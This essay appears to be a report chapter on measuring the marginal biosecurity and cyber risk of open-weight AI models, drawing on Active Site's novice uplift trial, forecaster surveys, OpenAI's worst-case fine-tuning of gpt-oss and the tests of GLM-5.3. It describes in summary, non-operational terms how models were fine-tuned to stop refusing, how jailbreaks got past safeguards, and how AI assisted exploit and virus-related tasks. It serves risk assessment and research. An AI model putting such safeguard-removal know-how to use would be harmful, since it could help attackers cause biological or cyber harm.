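Screening might also account for most of the drop from 1.25% to 0.4%. If so, a law on screening DNA orders would do more good than a law on model weights. The United States still had no DNA screening law in February 2026, according to the magazine Transformer. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, told the magazine that the "vast majority" of what people should do about biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

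### Active Site's trial

The experts had to imagine AI that helped non-experts make a virus because nobody had properly measured how much AI helped them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, had described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods. The Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model knows, not uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

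Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized controlled trial to measure uplift. Such a trial assigns people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can be credited to the condition. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying some kind of biology.

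Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone on five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

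The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. So although all the models were closed, the trial gives a fair idea of how much an open-weight model of the same ability, with its safeguards removed, would have helped a beginner. But the comparison group had the internet but no AI, so the trial doesn't show how much that open-weight model would add for someone who already had a safeguarded closed model or an older open one.

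Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the 6.6% as given, the data are compatible with an AI-group success rate from about 1.6% to 17%.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend, and Hong and colleagues found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the AI group had completed the step. This is weaker evidence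 than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who has finished the tenth step of a task has also finished the first nine, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it carries less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but it uses far more of the data. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and a very large one is unlikely.

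### What the trial could not detect

The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group finished that the trial had much less statistical power than they had intended. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

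Even so, the main result should change people's views somewhat. Nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI. Given nine successes in all, the probability that exactly four would be in the AI group is about 25% if AI makes no difference, 11% if it doubles the odds of success and 4% if it triples them. The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling, and about 6 times as likely as under a tripling. Someone who was 80% sure of a doubling, and thought the only alternative was no effect, should now be about 63% sure, and can still reasonably think a doubling is more likely than no effect.

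*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. In this trial, the researchers measured whether beginners could do separate, partly simplified tasks in eight weeks, in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. They did not measure whether beginners could set up a laboratory, obtain the materials or combine the steps into one project. Beginners would find a real project harder than the trial, with or without AI, but AI might also help with the planning and purchasing that the trial left out.

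### Who predicted the result

Before the result was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
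| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters were the most accurate, and the superforecasters clearly came closest on the success rates themselves. But the samples were small, and none of the differences between groups that the researchers tested was statistically significant.

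The virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, but they expected AI to make less relative difference than the superforecasters did, and this was closer to the truth. (The ratios in the last column are ratios of medians, so they may not match what any individual expected.) Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner but had a sound idea of how little a chatbot would help.

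One good result does not outweigh the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress in the 2022 tournament, because people who habitually expect little change will do well whenever AI helps less than expected.

The trial did measure the ability of unaided novices, which had been "a major point of disagreement" among experts, according to an essay for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, who helped to lead the trial. Five successes among 76 people is a small sample, but it makes the virologists' 30% very hard to defend. Righetti also co-wrote the survey with the 1.5% forecast, then published a trial result that pointed towards lower risk. That should reassure anyone who suspects that the organisers designed the trial to alarm people.

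### How they revised the risk of an outbreak

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result and answered again. Their forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 changed as follows:

| | All who answered again | The 15 most accurate about the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered their forecast | 26 | 6 |
| Left it unchanged | 30 | 8 |
| Raised it | 9 | 1 |
| Median before | 0.3% | 0.18% |
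| Median after | 0.2% | 0.10% |

More people lowered their forecasts than raised them, as one would expect after a result less alarming than most had predicted. But nearly half did not change theirs, even though the typical forecaster had expected about five times as many successes with AI as occurred.

Other answers help to explain this. The institute asked what people would think if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3%. If 25% did, it was 0.7%, and if 50% did, it was 1.3%. These three points lie close to a straight line:

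risk in % ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × percentage of the AI group that succeeds

Taken literally, the forecasts imply that about 0.2% of the risk would remain if no beginner ever succeeded. That makes sense because the question included laboratory accidents, and trained scientists and governments can also cause outbreaks. A trial with beginners would do little to change the forecast of someone who thinks most of the risk comes from these sources.

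The line also fits the 2025 survey surprisingly well. The median expert in that survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The questions differ, but both groups seem to have had a similar idea of how much beginners' abilities affect the risk. Their views differed from the trial's results mainly on how capable beginners were.

The published medians don't show whether each person changed their forecast as much as they had said such a result would change it. The institute collected conditional forecasts beforehand, so it could in principle check this for each person, which would be more informative than the change in the median.

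### Whether the forecasters converged

Parry and colleagues also report that forecasts of the outbreak ended up in a "notably narrower range", which they take as a sign of growing consensus. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

By then the forecasters had seen both the result of the trial and one another's forecasts, so the narrowing can't be credited to the trial. Someone who learns that her 3% is ten times the median may well lower it, whatever the trial's result. This can be sensible, because other people's forecasts are evidence too. To separate the two influences, the institute would have had to show some people only the result and others only the forecasts.

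The range of forecasts can also narrow without forecasters moving closer to agreement. Suppose one forecaster goes from 1% to 0.5% and another from 0.01% to 0.005%. The gap between them has halved in percentage points, but the first still thinks an outbreak is a hundred times as likely as the second does. Twelve people did not answer the second survey, and if their forecasts were unusually high or low, the range would have shrunk without anyone changing their mind.

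Even if the convergence was real, we can infer little from it about hostile camps. The institute had chosen participants in the 2023 AI collaboration because they disagreed, but it chose the biosecurity respondents for their expertise or forecasting record, and none of them had a side to defend. The middle half of the forecasts also leaves out the highest and lowest quarters, where the people who argue most fiercely about open weights would probably be.

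The forecasters agreed even more closely about what would happen next. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of five successes falls in that range. These were best guesses, so each forecaster may still have been quite unsure. But it looks as though most of them added a little to the last result, and by late 2026 there was some reason to think their forecasts were too low.

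### Why AI helped so little

One explanation for the trial's result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task or watching someone do it. If so, better written advice from newer models won't help beginners much. Another explanation is that the advice in the trial was bad, in which case better models should help a good deal.

The participants' impressions fit both. Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that beginners needed to see what to do. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers in the DNA task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what was going wrong.

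Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who work with SecureBio and RAND, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on choosing the right materials from a list, a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

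However, many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

| | Could have succeeded | Did succeed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| Reanalysis | 29 | 12 | 41% |

If all 60 had received good advice and then done as well as those 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people who pick the right materials may also be better with their hands, and Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the upper limit on the success rate. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it makes the tacit-knowledge explanation considerably weaker than it looked in February.

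They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The forecasters who expected 7% in a repeat of the trial did not have this information. However, the models were tested on old questions, not with new beginners, so only another trial would show how much of the improvement helps beginners in the laboratory.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. They are also at SecureBio and have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. That experience lends weight to their argument, but more than 90% of the people in both groups of the trial failed, even with a laboratory and all the materials provided.

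There is also evidence that newer models still have trouble guiding research. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the models had the necessary knowledge, but beginners, unlike experts, usually couldn't supply one. However, these were decisions in original research, and a beginner who follows an established procedure faces fewer of them.

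### Computer tasks and trained users

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based biology tasks than on hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using the models' full capability.

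Almost 90% of these novices said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed from the models despite the safeguards. This supports the case for openness, at least for the models in that study, because an open-weight model adds little risk if a closed model of the same ability already answers nearly everything. Those who favor caution can reply that the developer of a closed model can still improve its safeguards, and that the novices were study volunteers, not people a company might have reason to suspect.

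Trained people may benefit more from AI than beginners, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled attackers than about beginners, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was much more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on written plans and protocols. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but flaws kept even the best plans from being fully workable. Anthropic was testing its own models, but it had no commercial reason to exaggerate their danger, unless it wants stricter rules for its competitors.

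A plan on paper is still far from a laboratory result, and Righetti wants researchers to begin piloting hands-on trials with experts now. These trials will be harder to run because teams of experts are harder to recruit than students, and progress on something new is harder to judge than completion of a standard procedure.

### Trials and the speed of releases

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of leading sets of test questions in biology. Time was the greater problem, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model.

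He makes an exception for releases that cannot be undone. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable with a closed model while a trial runs, but for an open-weight model, a trial that finishes after the release is too late.

Researchers could test closed models with the filters off, as Active Site did, and treat the results as a preview of what open-weight models will offer once they catch up. Mozilla estimates that this takes about four months. Active Site's participants finished on 22 August 2025, and the results came out almost six months later, on 18 February 2026. If Mozilla's estimate is right, open-weight models had already caught up by then.

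## Measuring marginal risk: a shared framework and the release of gpt-oss

A laboratory trial takes months, and a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights usually wants an answer sooner, so developers compare models on tests that a computer can run and score. The result depends heavily on what they compare the new model with. In early 2024, a large group of researchers tried to make that choice more systematic.

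Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people were talking past one another because each study of misuse covered a different part of the problem. They proposed six steps for every such study to complete. The 25 authors came from 16 organisations, including several that build, host or promote open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. None worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The collaboration was broad, but there is little sign that it was adversarial. In the Open Source Initiative's *New risk assessment framework offers clarity for open AI models*, one co-author hoped for a debate about "today's reality, rather than hypothetical, future scenarios". Someone on the cautious side would be unlikely to put it that way, since they mostly worry about future models.

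### The six steps

The steps come from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, are a simple example.

1. Identify the threat. Say what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out and who that person is, because a lone hacker and a government have very different resources.
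2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent phishing emails long before language models existed.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email providers scan messages and the network traffic of senders, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, compared both with older technology and with closed models, whose safeguards also fail sometimes.
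5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The framework is demanding because half of its steps (2, 3 and 5) are mainly about the world rather than the model. For example, a model that writes flawless phishing emails adds little risk if email providers block them based on their source, and no test of the model's writing would reveal this.

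Kapoor and colleagues assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They found that open models already added considerable risk in the case of fake sexual images of real people. Older image editors required skill, but anyone could now use an open model that someone else had adapted to depict a particular person. Such models ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already many victims. The researchers judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for security flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years, and the researchers knew of no case in which a criminal had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, because a request to find a flaw in code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the programmer who wants to fix it.

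The judgement about software flaws relied on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and on more capable models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look much less secure after Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 in September 2026. This is a good argument for step 6, since readers who know the assumptions can tell when to stop relying on the conclusion.

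### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found all of them incomplete except the one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The phishing study barely examined how well existing email protections work. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which probably matters more. The cyberattack study, by Elizabeth Seger, whose argument for open models appeared earlier, and her colleagues, did not specify a kind of attacker or compare open models with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

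These six incomplete studies may still be right. Kapoor and colleagues say only that the studies do not, on their own, show that open models increased the risk. The studies also do not show that the risk was small, so the framework leaves open who bears the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also cannot weigh risks against benefits and does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

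### The safeguard-free model of 2023

The biology study among the seven was *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). This is the early MIT study that Stanford HAI criticized for lacking a comparison with the internet. It did have a comparator, but one suited to a different question.

Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. They could search the web and question two versions of Meta's Llama 2 side by side, the ordinary version and one without safeguards. The organisers told them to be completely open about their pretended wish to cause mass death, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The ordinary version almost always refused to help, while the version without safeguards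 nearly always tried. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came very close. All but one of the participants found the version without safeguards much more helpful.

The requests were undisguised because Gopal and colleagues wanted the ordinary version to stand in for a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, and asking openly was the surest way to make it refuse. But this builds the difference between the versions into the experiment. A real attacker would lie, and the researchers found that the ordinary version had the same knowledge and would reveal it to someone who tried hard enough to get around the safeguards.

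The study therefore shows how much the safeguards withheld from someone who announced bad intentions. The organisers would have needed a group with only the web to find out what the safeguard-free version added to a web search. Suppose people using the safeguard-free version found 60% of the key information (an invented figure). The model would have added little if a web-only group had found 55%, and a great deal if that group had found 10%, but the study cannot distinguish between these cases.

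Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that everything was already online. They replied that language models help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "[e]ase and apparent feasibility impact behavior". Both claims are plausible, but the first needed testing against a web-only group, like those in the later RAND and OpenAI studies.

Some of the criticism went too far. Stanford HAI describes the study's main recommendation as "to essentially ban open foundation models". Gopal and colleagues did write that avoiding the spread of weights appeared necessary, but they specifically proposed making developers who release weights liable for catastrophic damage and requiring them to insure against it. A model with no dangerous biological abilities would have been cheap to insure. They also accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet dangerous enough for open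 release to do net harm. They were mainly concerned about future models, and comparing Llama 2 users with a web-only group would have revealed little about those.

### The US government's version

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, handled the report and received 332 public comments. Commenters as different as Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security urged it to consider marginal risk. Such agreement is rare, but people who agree on the term can still choose different comparators.

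NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a chapter of the report, counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights that anyone can already download.

Requiring all three means comparing a new model with the strongest alternative already available. In the earlier example of criminals with a new model, that gives 3 extra attacks a year rather than 30. This comparison is used because restricting future releases can't remove the models people already have. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one.

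NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, including how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and be ready to act. It also warned that because researchers mostly study models that are already public, the evidence that would justify withholding a model might appear only after its release.

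### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

A developer can avoid part of this trap by attacking its own model before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of risk when anyone can remove the refusals, so the OpenAI team asked how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model.

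The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Playing this role, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They did not publish the resulting models.

For biology, they compared the result with o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

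| Biology test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
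| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better |

The specially trained model outscored human experts on the long answers but scored below them on finding errors in procedures. SecureBio, the non-profit whose virology test was mentioned earlier, helped run four more sets of questions. On average, the specially trained model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

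The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The team tested the models on hacking puzzles from competitions and on five simulated computer networks. On professional-level puzzles, the specially trained model improved slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on any of the networks without hints. The model's main failings were general, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would attract attention.

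OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available, without substantially advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. Outside organisations including SecureBio and METR gave feedback on the work, but OpenAI designed the study, interpreted the results and made the decision.

### How fair the comparisons were

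The OpenAI team gave its own model special training but tested the rival open-weight models without it. This biases the comparison against gpt-oss, because if a rival without this training matches a specially trained gpt-oss, a specially trained rival would probably do better still. The team also compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without web access, with the rivals, and at least one rival scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

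It is harder to say whether a real attacker could get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons one might, including their small training sets and the simple software tools around the model. If an attacker could, they underestimated the absolute danger. Their estimate of marginal risk would be less affected, because the same attacker could presumably get more out of Kimi K2 as well.

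The finding that a downloadable model was about as good as o3 would not reassure someone who accepted the forecast in the 2025 expert survey. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But SecureBio's team had also found that o3 matched top virologists, and that ability led the median expert in the survey to forecast a fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic.

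Using a version of o3 that never refuses also assumes that attackers can completely bypass a closed model's safeguards. If they can't, the comparison understates the risk that open weights add. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against assuming that closed models are safe, but assuming that their safeguards are useless would be just as wrong. The gpt-oss tests did not address how much those safeguards slow down a real attacker, which is one of the main questions dividing the two camps.

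For cybersecurity, the tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, so they don't show what it added to other open-weight models. The missing comparison mattered little because every model failed on the simulated networks, but it would be very important for a model that succeeded.

### What the tests settled

The tests answered some disputed questions. They showed that a model's refusals are a poor guide to its danger after release. Ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused them all, while the specially trained version beat the experts. The tests also made it hard to claim that gpt-oss was far ahead of other open-weight models in biology, or that a few million dollars of extra training would have made it an expert at hacking in 2025.

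But nobody measured what people could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues treated marginal risk as depending only on test scores, though they acknowledge that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run or adapt, might matter too. Nobody knows how many extra attacks an advantage of 3 to 5 points would cause. It might cause none if attackers lack laboratory skill, materials or accomplices rather than knowledge. Active Site's trial provided some evidence about laboratory skill, but only six months after the weights became public.

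Judged against the six steps, OpenAI's study is strong on the attacker, comparisons between models and its own uncertainties, but it covers existing risks and defences, and how defenders might respond, in much less detail. It also doesn't specify how big a lead over the other open-weight models would have been too big. Without a figure agreed in advance, a critic can accept every score and still dispute the word "small".

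### When the comparator moves

The models available for comparison changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio compared gpt-oss only with the older DeepSeek model. OpenAI's own tests included both newer models, and in those tests gpt-oss's lead over the best rival was often smaller or absent.

If the baseline keeps moving, each release in a series can look harmless while the total risk rises. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

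Suppose criminals carry out 20 serious attacks a year with the open-weight models they already have, and a developer may release a new model if it raises that number by no more than 10%. Ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the number by the full 10%. After n releases, there are 20 × 1.1ⁿ attacks a year.

| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
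|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 29.3 | 32.2 | 2.9 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 |

Every release passes, but the number of attacks more than doubles. The permitted increase also grows because it is a percentage of a rising total. A fixed ceiling of 30 attacks a year would have stopped the fifth release.

Advocates of openness can reasonably reply that withholding a model achieves very little if an equivalent one is already available or soon will be. If the fifth developer withholds its model and a competitor releases an equally capable one four months later, the lag that Mozilla estimates, the developer prevents 2.9 × 4/12 ≈ 1 attack, and its users go without the model's benefits for those four months.

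Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different decisions. The fifth developer controls only its own release, so about one attack is the right figure for its choice. A government, or a group of developers who could all agree to the ceiling, should compare ten releases with four. The difference is 51.9 − 29.3 = 22.6 attacks a year. Using the one-attack figure to argue against a common rule would be a mistake, as would using the 22.6 figure to blame a single company.

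The reply is weaker if the equivalent models exist partly because of earlier releases. Developers can build on one another's published weights, so a release may bring the next one forward. If it does, the developer bears some responsibility for the competing model it cites as an equivalent. Improving defences would also weaken the objection. The example holds defences constant, but by the tenth release defenders will have had the same models too. A common ceiling works only if it covers nearly everyone, including developers in other countries, and whether it can is a political question that can't be settled by testing models.

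### Proposals from 2026

Two proposals from 2026 try to fill some of these gaps. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, focuses on the first of the six steps. Zhang wants evaluators to describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial.

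This would have made the gpt-oss results easier to interpret. The imagined attacker was an expert team with millions of dollars, while OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns help for beginners. The two may be connected, because a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for beginners to download. But this assumes that attackers would behave that way, and people who disagree about that will interpret the same scores differently.

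Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, go further. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3. It combines OpenAI's approach, in which the developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible, with a comparison against existing tools and closed models. Developers then place the model in one of three zones:

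- Green: the risk is acceptable even if someone modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as giving access to vetted researchers first.
- Red: the model crosses a line that the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues include both sides of the argument about moving comparators. They say a model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, but they also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases. They want developers to review periodically whether the trend calls for a different threshold. The red lines are absolute, so they should eventually stop a long series of small increases, provided the lines don't move. Tse and colleagues also consider how well a society can withstand attacks,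 so the same model might be acceptable in one year and not in another.

One part of the framework again relies on a moving comparator. Models that exceed the best closed ones get the most intensive testing, while those "well below the frontier" need only simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, a model with today's most advanced abilities will fall into the lenient group within a year or two, even if attackers have found new uses for it and defences have not improved. A developer that used only this rule could release it after a simplified evaluation. Preventing a dangerous release would then depend on the red lines, but a simplified evaluation may not be thorough enough to show that a model has crossed one.

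## The dispute over GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

Z.ai, which helped Concordia AI write that framework, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A US government centre, a rival company and a security firm tested it, and each found it better at breaking into software than earlier open-weight models. Hardly anyone disputed those results, but people disagreed about what attackers and defenders would do with the model. By October, one side was citing the lack of disasters as evidence.

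### Two weeks' notice

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. The company had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack, only those two models did better.

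Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch for Reuters, list Z.ai's safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. But Z.ai admitted on X that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. In July NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had given a similar caveat when it reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models.

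The delay could give defenders a short head start, but it could not make the model any safer once criminals had it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had permanently restricted their own most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned of the risk on 17 August. Others were more impressed by the precautions, and Baptista and Chen quote one observer who thought Chinese management of open-weight risks was becoming more sophisticated.

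The weights came out around the end of the month. Within days, several developers had published versions that no longer refused requests.

### What the tests found

On 17 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

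Anthropic followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but had given only to trusted defenders. Blanco summarises the main results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench | 50 | 56 |
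| Attempts that took full control of a program, in 100 other tasks | 4% | 6% |

On ExploitBench the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. But the test covers only flaws in one component of the Chrome browser, and it has just 41 tasks, according to Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anthropic therefore presumably made ten attempts at each task, so most of the 50 successes could have come from a handful of tasks. The second test covers more software, and the older models GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded on it.

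Anthropic also paired GLM-5.3 with a human expert. In one day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working exploit. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The tests were simulations in which no code ran, so they show how readily the model helped an attacker, but not whether the attack would have succeeded.

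A month later, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and failed the other ten every time. A year earlier, OpenAI's gpt-oss could not complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The networks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress precisely, but the change looks real.

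### Why agreement about capability was easy

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who builds open models, became the best-known critic of the warnings about GLM-5.3, but he wrote that "by all measures" the model had reached the level at which people had feared Mythos. Fasano and colleagues accepted that the model's abilities could also benefit defenders. In most of the disputes described so far, the two sides took much longer to reach this much agreement.

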